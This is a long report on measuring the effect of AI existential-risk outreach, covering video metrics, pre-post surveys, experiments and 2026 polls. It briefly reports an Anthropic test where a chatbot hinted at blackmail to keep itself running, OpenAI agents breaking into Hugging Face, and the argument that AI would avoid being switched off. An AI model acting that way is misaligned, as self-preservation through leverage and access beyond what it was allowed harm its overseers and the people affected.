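Viewer-minutes are more informative than view counts, but they still measure only the first step from a view to a changed institution. Adding them up also treats every minute as equal. If 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction and 4 million watch an hour-long one, the long video has the higher total, with 240 million viewer-minutes to 200 million. Michael Dickens, one of the critics quoted in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, thinks that someone's hundredth minute probably matters far less than their first. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act because of a video that lasts a minute or less, and that a book, which takes about 1,000 minutes to read, is much more likely to move them. Both claims are plausible, because the first minute probably does most to make someone aware of the subject, while later ones do more for understanding.

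*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* argues that if Abramovitch cares about action, the formula should count actions. In May 2025 a little-known channel called Siliconversations published a video about how to email politicians about AI with a tool made by ControlAI. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A video that ControlAI made with Rational Animations had 1.4 million views and apparently led to far fewer emails. Siliconversations spent its whole video asking people to write. The critic had a stake, having created The Inside View, which Abramovitch had scored poorly, but the email example doesn't depend on how anyone rates that channel.

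By ControlAI's own count, about 30,000 people had sent more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers, or roughly five each. There was one email for every 40 views, but at that rate the 2,000 emails came from about 400 people, or one person for every 200 views.

Emails to lawmakers, like minutes watched, are only a step towards winning lawmakers' support. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that these alone won over between five and ten members of parliament, or at least 1,000 emails per supporter. About half of the British lawmakers whom ControlAI briefs in person go on to support its campaign, according to Miotti. This comparison may understate the effect of the emails, since lawmakers may be more willing to accept a briefing after hearing from voters. Still, judging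 a campaign by emails could misdirect its money just as easily as judging it by minutes watched.

*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* also acknowledges that counting actions is short-sighted, because a video may be the first step towards a career change that takes years. It suggests comparing videos only with others that serve the same purpose, such as introducing the subject, prompting an action or informing people already in the field. It gives extra credit to original work, arguing that a fifth video about AI 2027 changes a viewer's mind less than a first viewing of *Writing Doom*. These corrections are sensible, but each requires guessing another weight.

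By 2021, Miles had noticed that many people enjoyed his videos but did nothing further. He told Clearer Thinking that they would gladly have done more but saw nothing obvious to do. He responded by starting a Discord server, where members discussed questions from the YouTube comments and a bot called Stampy posted the best replies. This project later became AISafety.info.

### Titles and accuracy

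Drew Spartz, a founder of Team Human, told the creators in Berkeley about a video on his channel, Species. It covered a test by Anthropic where a chatbot hinted that it might blackmail someone to keep itself running. The video flopped at first. Then Spartz found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper and replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". The video went on to get 10 million views, he said.

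The title came from the paper, but many more people see a title than click on it, and those who scroll past learn that an AI did something involving murder without learning that it happened in an experiment. The new wording may also not have caused the video's success, because YouTube sometimes starts recommending a video for other reasons. Spartz's advice would be tempting even if it were wrong, because nobody can see how the video would have done under its old title.

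Some of this is ordinary practice, such as testing thumbnails, the small pictures that viewers click on. 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* says the team makes dozens of versions for each of the channel's videos, most of them after launch. Choosing the version that attracts the most viewers is harmless if every version is fair, but click tests don't measure fairness. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' review of its first two videos complained that the one about AI 2027 lacked important caveats. Missing caveats matter more in a video than on a website because an editor can't easily add them after publication, and this video has had 8.9 million views.

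Abramovitch's formula doesn't penalize any of this. Fidelity measures whether viewers receive the intended message, and agreement measures whether the funder likes it. Neither measures whether the message is true, so a misleading video could score well on both. Adding a weight for accuracy would be simple, and a fact-checker could set it more objectively than anyone can set the other weights.

Miles has a stricter rule. He wants any video he makes to be the best one on its subject, because he sees no point in making one if he would recommend somebody else's. He often abandons videos halfway and publishes irregularly, which YouTube discourages. He could work this way because he lived on grants and donations from viewers. He blamed advertising for much of the poor science on television, whereas Abramovitch sees advertising income as a good sign, since it suggests that people want to watch.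 Both are probably partly right, because advertising income shows that a channel has an audience but also gives its owner a reason to use sensational words such as "murder" in titles.

### Sponsorship and trust

Viewers who learn that a campaign paid for a video may trust it less. Green, whose channel ControlAI sponsored, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wanted viewers to hear a range of views on AI. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of the industry's hype and with an author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill us is "silly". A sponsored presenter may therefore disagree with the sponsor and say so publicly.

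This openness didn't satisfy the blogger at fromjason.xyz, who attacked Green for promoting the book and for a second video whose arguments sounded to the blogger like Sam Altman's. The blogger believes that talk of an AI apocalypse helps large companies get laws that shut out their competitors. Labeling a video as sponsored doesn't address this objection, which is to the message and the people behind it.

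The distrust is partly about how AI safety people come across. CJ the X, a video essayist who advised the fellows at "Plz Don't Kill Us", told Transformer that the people who warn that AI might kill everyone "use AI more than anybody I know". Wyn, one of the fellows, compared many AI safety people to Mark Zuckerberg, whom people disbelieve because he talks like a robot. Likeable outsiders may help, but only if the audience doesn't come to see them as paid spokespeople. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices, thinks there is a real risk that many in the movement are too close to AI companies, though he denies that they raise the alarm to help those companies.

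Campaigners reply that they are more open than their opponents. Team Human says it paid no one to sign and that creators must label videos sponsored separately by the Center for AI Safety, according to Diario TI. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) found more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't mention payment. Undisclosed payment is not unusual among influencers. In a test for *Pay to Say* (2026), NewsGuard offered TikTok influencers money to support election candidates without disclosing the payment, and 35% agreed.

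That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only one side pays creators, but it may do little to reassure viewers. Those who have learned that many influencers hide payments may suspect the honest ones too. An advertising label could also weaken the message, as Orchinik and Rand's warning weakened their political chatbot. The campaigners' stronger reply is that the alternative is 8,000 views. Miotti argues that governments won't make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence until both officials and the public understand the danger, and that hardly anyone does yet. On that view, reaching a million sceptical viewers matters more than reaching a few thousand who already agree.

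## Testing whether newcomers change their minds

Only a few researchers have surveyed people to learn whether material about AI existential risk changes their beliefs, which view counts don't measure. Most found that people worry more immediately after hearing the argument. Researchers know little yet about how long the worry lasts, or whether the people who feel it could explain the reasons for it.

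### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who led the discussion, ran a pre-post study, asking the same audience members the same questions before and after the event. They published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

Soares summarised his argument in about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One objection was that chatbots may be easier to align than older kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

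In both surveys, attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. They picked one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints. About 180 people came, of whom 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

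Among those 89, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The table leaves out one person who had never heard of the subject.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
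|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

People who already knew the argument changed their estimates less, as we would expect if the evening taught the others something. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just found the talk eye-opening may have decided that they had known very little before, which would produce the same pattern. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show anything about experts in general. Field found no clear change in concern when AI experts read texts about safety.

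The study had no comparison group. This matters less than usual over a single hour, because little else could have changed the audience's minds. Still, people may have answered differently the second time just because they had thought about the question for longer. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 was about 4.4 points, not 6.4.

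These were not typical newcomers either, since 57% of the 89 had put the risk at 40% or higher before the talk. Soares also helped assess his own talk. He and Kestin list most of these weaknesses, but in their conclusion they describe the change as a rise in the median from 50% to 70%. The average is a better guide, because with only seven ranges the median moves a whole range at a time, and a few people changing ranges can shift it by 20 points.

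Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had heard only a little about the subject before. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. It may be, but it is also concerning, because an hour with a persuasive speaker shouldn't make a newcomer much surer about a question that divides experts.

### Early studies of articles and videos

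The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public more aware of such risks, had used the same design more than three years earlier. In December 2022 it recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. It divided them into ten groups of 50 and showed each group a news article or video about AI risk. Before and after, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and estimated the chance that AI would do it.

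The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. About 40% of people added AI to their list or moved it up, ranging from 26% for the least effective item to 64% for the most effective. Videos were more effective than articles on average. A commenter warned against applying the results to the whole public, because Prolific's American users are unusually liberal and educated, and 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

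In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again 50 to each. Every item raised the average estimate. An article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time raised it most, by 11 points, while a Fox News article was among the weakest at about 4. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets have more effect, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in Time, CNN, CNBC or The Economist, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But a second Time article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, also raised the average by only about 4 points. The gap between the two Time articles suggests that the content mattered at least as much as the outlet.

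Before reading anything, 6.9% of participants in December 2022 mentioned AI as a possible cause of extinction without prompting. In April 2023, 12.3% did, a rise of 78%, which the Observatory misreports as 178%. ChatGPT had become famous in the meantime, and at least 80% of people in each April group had heard of it. A campaigner who surveyed a town in both months and gave a few talks in between could easily have credited the talks with the whole rise. A comparison group protects against this mistake because the news affects both groups.

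### Asking people whether they have changed

A cheaper method is to survey people once, after they have read something, and ask whether it changed their minds. Noah Wilson did this in *Effective AI Outreach* with 100 Americans and four short texts. Each text made a different argument: that many experts are worried, that AI takes its goals literally, that people training a superintelligence are like an eight-year-old hiring someone to run a trillion-dollar company, or that people might lose control gradually as AI takes over more decisions. People took three minutes on average to read one text and answer the questions. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

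The answer options made these high percentages likely. People could choose one answer for less concern, one for no change and three for more concern (slightly, moderately or much), so an undecided reader who picked the middle option would be counted as "slightly more concerned". Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family, who probably knew what he hoped to find.

A deeper problem with asking people how much they have changed is that they use the question to report their opinion. Graham and Coppock (2021) call this response substitution in *Asking About Attitude Change*. They discuss a poll about Roy Moore, a Republican Senate candidate in Alabama whom several women had accused of sexual misconduct against them when they were underage. When pollsters asked voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him, 29% said more likely. Few of them can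 have meant that the allegations were a point in his favour, and they were instead saying that they supported him anyway.

A reader who was already very worried about AI could likewise tick "much more concerned" in Wilson's survey without having become more worried. Graham and Coppock compared such questions with randomised experiments, which assign people by chance to see the information or not, and found that the questions exaggerate change. The questions also get the direction of an effect wrong far more often than an alternative that Graham and Coppock recommend, according to *Errata*, a later note that corrects some details but none of the conclusions.

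An alternative is to ask people their opinion, then ask what they would have answered without the information. In one survey before Donald Trump's first impeachment, 72% of respondents gave the same answer to both questions, and the average difference was 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. An outreach group with no budget could ask, "How concerned are you about catastrophic risks from AI?" and then, "How would you have answered if you hadn't watched this video?" People can guess wrongly, so this method measures how much they think their opinion changed.

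Wilson did assign the four texts at random, so they can be compared fairly. The story about gradual loss of control scored highest, at 1.88 on a scale where 1 meant slightly more concerned and 2 meant moderately more concerned. The text about literal goals scored lowest, at 1.24, but chance could explain the gap. People also spent over four minutes on the survey with the story and just over three on the one about literal goals, so any real difference might come partly from the texts' different lengths.

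Wilson reports a medium effect size for concern and interprets this as a moderate impact on readers. But the statistic, Cohen's f, measures how much average concern differed between the four groups. It would be zero if all four texts had raised concern by the same amount, however large. Wilson would have needed a fifth group that read about something else to find out whether any of the texts raised concern.

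### Adding a comparison group

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that reading about existential risk changes people's answers. It reports three randomised experiments run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the writing style would not differ between groups.

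Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range. Chance could explain that rise once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 predictions in advance, and if all 69 had been false, three or four would still have looked true at the usual 5% threshold.

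The study mainly tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. It found no consistent sign of this, since most people stayed more worried about immediate harms whichever headlines they saw. Organisers therefore needn't fear that an extinction message will crowd out other concerns, but a handful of headlines won't make extinction most people's main worry either.

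Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a different question, whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. Participants read seven or eight pages about chatbots' underlying models or about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films. One version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The human terms made little or no difference to most answers, so using them probably doesn't frighten readers much.

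To check that a single session could shift views at all, Hou and colleagues gave another 100 people a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. They kept the 97 who passed a reading test. Afterwards these readers saw AI's effect on society much less favourably and had less faith in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for their views on losing control of AI, which is central to the argument for existential risk. The packet had little or no effect on their views about whether AI would replace human workers.

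Hou and colleagues express this evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a change means the data are ten times as likely if views changed as if they didn't. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. It measures the strength of the evidence, so it can be very large even when the change is modest.

The Doomsday result is also weaker than it looks. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing and loss of control before and after the reading, to avoid repetition. They compared Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, so a harder set of questions afterwards could by itself have produced the fall in confidence. Comparing them with the other 718 participants, who answered the same surveys after reading neutral material, would have avoided this problem. The result on society is more trustworthy because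 that question was the same both times.

A comparison group can read nothing, as in Hoes and Gilardi's control condition, or do something similar on another subject. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, control participants chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. In a test of a ten-minute video about AI risk, showing the comparison group a ten-minute video on another subject is usually better than showing them nothing, because both groups spend the same time and reach the final questions equally tired.

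Talks are harder to test because people choose to attend. If more people apply than there are seats, organisers can draw lots for the seats and survey both the winners and the losers a month later. The lottery makes the two groups comparable, but the result applies only to people who want to attend such a talk. If there is room for everyone, organisers can survey a random half of the audience on the way in and the other half on the way out. Nobody answers twice, so people's earlier answers can't influence their later ones, but those surveyed on the way out may still want to please the speaker.

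### People who guess the wanted answer

Researchers call this wish to please an experimenter demand effect. Someone who has just read three articles about AI disasters can guess the purpose of the next question and may give the answer the researchers seem to want. Sceptics of outreach studies often raise this problem, which would be serious if it were common.

The evidence suggests that experimenter demand effects are usually small. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews recent tests and concludes that the impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. *Demand effects in survey experiments* repeated five kinds of political science experiment with more than 12,000 people and told a random selection what the experiment was about. Knowing this made little difference to the results.

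This is reassuring about Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, because their participants were also strangers answering online. It is less reassuring about an audience that has just spent an hour with a book's author, or friends who are doing Wilson a favour. An outreach group can easily test for the problem by telling half its participants, "We expect this video to make people more worried." If they answer like the other half, demand effects probably explain little of the result.

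### What remains a month later

None of these researchers followed up with their participants, so nobody knows how much of the change lasted. The Observatory assumed, based on earlier research on other topics, that about half of such effects persist. In the British experiments on political conversations with AI, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If the Harvard audience's 6.4-point rise faded at the same rate, it would have shrunk to between 2.3 and 2.7 points by April.

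That is only a rough guide. People who have just learned about a new idea may forget it faster than people who have revised an opinion about taxes, or they may notice AI in the news more often and grow more worried. Salience might also fade at a different rate from belief.

Some people drop out before a follow-up survey. Those who found a video interesting are more likely to open an email about it, so those who reply may show an effect that the whole group wouldn't. Researchers can check whether as many people return from the control group, and whether those who return gave similar answers at the start. They can also record behaviour that doesn't rely on people's memory, such as clicking on a reading list or signing up for a course.

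### How many people a test needs

The smaller the difference a researcher hopes to find, the more people the study needs. For a trial with two equal groups, the standard formula is:

people in each group = 2 × (standard deviation)² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (difference)²

The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. Suppose it is 28 points on a scale from 0% to 100%, which is about as much variation as if everyone picked a number at random. The 1.96 comes from a 5% significance level, which means a video with no effect would have a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size the researcher is looking for.

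To detect a rise of 6 points, about what the Harvard event achieved, each group needs 2 × 784 × 7.84 / 36, or about 340 people. If a video and an article are both known to work, the difference between them might be only 2 points, and finding out which works better would then take 2 × 784 × 7.84 / 4, or about 3,100 people per group. A difference one third the size takes nine times as many people because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

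This is why small studies can show that outreach has an effect but rarely which kind works best. With 50 people in each group, the Observatory could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points between two items. Even if measuring each person's change halved the variation, the smallest difference it could reliably detect would be about 8 points, and its best and worst items of April 2023 were only about 7 points apart. Choosing between two videos on such evidence is little better than choosing at random.

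Researchers can run a much smaller trial if they ask everyone the main question beforehand and adjust for the answers. If the correlation between first and second answers is 0.8, the trial needs 36% as many people (1 − 0.8²). The two examples above would then need about 120 and 1,100 people in each group. The correlation may well be that high when most people don't change their minds, as at Harvard.

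Trials of short material cost little. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 people, or about $1.57 each. At that price, even without the first question, a trial to detect 6 points would cost about $1,100 and one to detect 2 points less than $10,000. For longer material, Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 per person for sessions averaging 38 minutes. At that price, the 6-point trial would cost about $11,000, which is still about 7% of what 80,000 Hours spent on its second video.

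A follow-up needs a larger budget. If an effect of 2.5 points remains after a month, detecting it takes about 2,000 people in each group at the end. If 70% of participants return, the researchers have to recruit about 2,800 per group at the start. Organizations that make similar videos could share one trial, so that each doesn't have to pay for its own control group.

### Persuading and teaching

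All of these studies measured what people believed or how worried they were, but someone can learn the argument without becoming more worried. Suppose one viewer puts the risk at 90% because of films, then drops to 60% after learning that experts dispute several steps of the argument. Another starts at 2% and rises to 20%. Their average falls from 46% to 40%, so the video would look like a failure in a survey of beliefs, though both viewers may now understand the subject better. The two Harvard experts who lowered their estimates may have heard a good objection.

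Hou and colleagues came closest to measuring understanding, by requiring each reader to answer at least 7 of 9 questions about the texts correctly. But they used the test only to remove careless readers. It removed 3 of the 100 people who read the Doomsday packet, and 38 of the 200 who read one of the packets about language models. This can bias a randomised trial, because only the keenest readers of a duller text stay in the study. It is safer to check people's attention before they read anything, or to keep everyone in the analysis.

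Questions with one right answer also can't show whether someone could discuss the subject. Two open questions would do better:

> Some people think that advanced AI could end human control of the future. Explain their reasoning as they would. What is the best reason to doubt their argument, and which part of the argument does it apply to?

The first answer could earn up to four points, one for each step of the argument: AI could become more capable than people, it could have goals nobody intended, it would have a reason to avoid being switched off, and correction could come too late. "Robots will turn evil" would earn no points, while "AI could get cleverer than us, and if it's after something we didn't mean, it won't let us stop it" would earn three.

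What people recall from films is a good test of whether they understand the argument or only have a vivid picture of machines attacking people. When Engagious told its focus groups about the Hugging Face incident in a script that openly mentioned science fiction, people brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *Maximum Overdrive*. Someone who recalls that, to finish its mission, the computer in *2001* kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it has understood the third step.

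The second answer could earn one point for naming a doubt about a particular step and another for giving a reason. Rethink Priorities asked Americans why they disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction, and their objections vary a lot by this standard. Many thought other threats were more urgent, which is a good reason to disagree about priorities but not an objection to the argument. Another 23.4% simply rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. About 9% expected people to stay in control, which would earn one point, or two with a reason. About 5% thought AI couldn't do harm, for example because it isn't sentient. That example would earn no points, because the argument doesn't depend on AI being sentient.

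Kestin's argument about chatbots learning from human writing would earn both points. So would the reply that an AI system with a use for power won't necessarily seek it.

The complaint about distraction is harder to mark. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates it into the premises that talk of existential risk turns political attention to the future and that this takes attention away from present harms. The paper finds little support for either, which fits the results of Hoes and Gilardi. Even if both were true, they would count against talking about the risk, not against its existence. A reader who can explain this has understood more than one who only repeats the complaint.

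Two people should mark each answer without knowing whether its writer saw the explainer, and at least one of them should doubt the explainer's conclusion. Otherwise answers may get higher marks for agreeing with it. The control group should answer too, because many newcomers can already explain part of the argument from what they've seen in the news.

A group could also end by showing everyone a bad argument for AI risk, for example that AI must be about to kill us because a chatbot once threatened a user. Viewers who learned something from the explainer should be better than the control group at spotting the flaw. If they find the argument more convincing than the control group does, the explainer has probably made them easier to frighten.

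## Effects on public attention

Experiments can show that a video changed its viewers' minds, but national polls rarely show why opinion has moved. The second half of 2026 is especially hard to interpret because Americans heard about a serious AI incident, a warning from inside the industry and several outreach campaigns within about three months. By late September, most told pollsters they were worried that AI could threaten humanity. It is far less clear whether outreach contributed much to this worry, or how many Americans would rank AI among the top problems.

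### The polls of September 2026

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that his posts on X had more than 100 million views by 11 September. Fewer than 100 million people will have read them, since one person can account for several views. Politicians of both parties responded within days. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative, asked for a special session of Congress on AI, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the situation an emergency.

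Politico and the research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. To reduce the risks, 48% wanted to pause AI development, while 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried AI models would act on their own to harm people.

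The highest figure came on 30 September from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% of Americans said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, or 73% in all. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could honestly answer "somewhat concerned".

In March, 41% of Americans polled by YouGov had said they were concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race. That question covered every technology, not just AI, so it might have been expected to worry more people. The 32-point gap between the two polls combines any real change over the summer with the difference in wording between "will cause" and "could potentially threaten", and these figures can't separate the two.

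The answers a poll offers matter just as much. Politico's poll offered a choice between a pause and continued development, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. A campaigner for a pause could therefore quote 48%, 30% or, by combining Quinnipiac's "stop" and "slow down" answers, 77%. Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing harm on their own. Humans were the greater worry for 52% and AI agents for 33%, so many of the 73% probably weren't thinking mainly of the loss of control that most outreach describes.

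A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC avoided the subject of extinction. It surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, and the results were published on 8 October. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it was too slow. Eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

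In November, Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* to see how much question wording could explain the negative views. He used only surveys that recruit people at random, excluding opt-in panels, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew Research Center asked a random panel, 3% did. YouGov's polls use an opt-in panel, so their exact percentages deserve more caution than Quinnipiac's.

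The five surveys asked different questions, but all found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest chose a middle answer. In Ipsos's, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. Roser's comparison is good evidence that Americans dislike AI, but it can't show when or why they came to dislike it.

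### Before and after the summer

Comparing answers to the same question over time would help, though Our World in Data notes that such data on AI is rare. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 55% expected more harm, compared with 53% in September, and 34% expected more good both times. The Hugging Face incident, Coxon's posts and weeks of news coverage came between the two polls.

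The share of Americans who say AI is advancing too quickly didn't jump either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63% in February, one point below the AP-NORC result seven months later. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. The pollsters worded their questions differently, which could hide a small rise but probably not a large one.

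Public opinion of AI seems to have worsened before the summer. In a May survey by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, Semafor reports. The share who thought AI development was led by people who don't represent their interests rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Over that year outreach turned to mass audiences, but AI also spread through offices and classrooms, and the polls don't show which affected opinion more.

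Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, and 38% in 2022. The share jumped to 52% in 2023 and then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years. Pew's 2021 question described AI slightly differently, but that can't explain the jump in 2023.

| Date | Campaign, incident or warning | Polls and searches |
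|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 38% more concerned than excited in 2022 |
| 2023 | An open letter asks for a pause in AI development, AI company heads sign the extinction statement, and Britain hosts a summit at Bletchley Park | 52% more concerned than excited. Very few searches for "AI extinction" |
| August 2025 | News reports link a teenager's suicide to a chatbot | Searches for "AI regulation" rise from almost nothing |
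| February 2026 | The Future of Life Institute advertises on a large scale | 63% think AI is advancing too quickly |
| March to June 2026 | An attack on Sam Altman's home in April | 55% expect more harm than good in March. 52% are more concerned than excited in June |
| July 2026 | OpenAI admits that its agents broke into Hugging Face. More than 1,000 staff at AI companies petition for a way to slow down | |
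| September 2026 | Coxon resigns | 63% see at least a moderate risk to humanity. 53% expect more harm than good. 64% think AI is developing too fast |
| October 2026 | Team Human launches | Half are very concerned about AI's role in the economy |

The 2023 jump is the only large change in Pew's figures. The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out that year, but ChatGPT had just become famous too. Search data suggest that ChatGPT contributed more to the jump. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the warnings of 2023, and that hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" until the suicide stories of late August 2025. Searches are an imperfect measure, since people can hear about a letter on the news and never look it up. But if the warnings had made many people curious, more would probably have searched.

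Supporters of outreach can answer that general questions about AI don't measure concern about extinction, which was the subject of the warnings. Someone can believe that AI will help at work next year and still think it may kill everyone later. YouGov has asked directly about AI ending humanity since 2023, and concern about that rose, though only among liberals. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described growing worry in the same week of September. It is quite possible that fear of extinction rose while the general view of AI stayed the same, because most Americans already had a poor view of it.

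### Concern and importance

In mid-2025 most people were worried about AI but thought other problems mattered more. About 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But when the Seismic Foundation asked people in five countries that June which problems mattered most, without prompting them to mention AI, they ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The ranking matters because voters and politicians have to choose between problems.

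Since then AI has moved up. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report, draws on Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which asked about AI for the first time in April 2026. Two fears about AI entered the top ten. About 52% of respondents feared that it would harm politics, which ranked third, and about 50% that it would harm the economy. Corrupt officials ranked first, at 61%. The survey doesn't show how much fear of AI had grown, because Chapman hadn't asked about it before.

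By the autumn, pollsters who gave voters a list of issues often included AI on it. Kauno diena's *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, a Lithuanian guide to the American midterm elections, reports that AI regulation was among the main factors in voters' decisions in a September Emerson College poll. But when Pew asked voters to say in their own words what they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about, 29% named the economy. Ethics in government came second with 9%, so at most 9% named AI.

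Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports a survey of 5,062 adults that ended on 4 October. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Slightly fewer (48%) were very concerned about people being unable to find work, but far more were very concerned about the prices of food and consumer goods (73%) and of petrol and energy (74%). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes a similar result from an AP-NORC survey, in which the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI.

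The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) includes a truck driver, Ron Theusch, whose comments suggest what such answers mean. He mentioned *The Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going. His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. A pollster could count him as concerned about AI, and even as ranking the issue high, but a campaign against superintelligence might struggle to persuade him to attend a meeting.

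80,000 Hours centred its December 2026 appeal to readers on this gap. It reasons that politicians fear public opinion, and above all fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. It argues that the American government could fairly easily stop a race to superintelligence if that were its first priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue such a system and they depend on machines from a handful of factories. But making this the first priority would probably require voters to rank AI risk among their top three issues, and in the midterms it ranked far lower.

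The polls support this diagnosis, although a group that wants more people to campaign has an interest in finding that more campaigning is needed. Trippenbach and colleagues cite political scientists on why an issue's rank among public concerns matters. When the public thinks an issue is unimportant, officials and organised interests largely decide what happens, and in AI the best-funded of those interests are the companies.

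Even if people rank AI high among their concerns, this may do little to reduce the risk of extinction. Data centres were the AI issue that most obviously influenced votes in 2026, and the Los Angeles Times describes them as prominent in major races. EconoTimes reports a poll in which 72% of people opposed having an AI data centre in their community. A politician who blocks one responds to public pressure about AI but doesn't affect what the companies build elsewhere.

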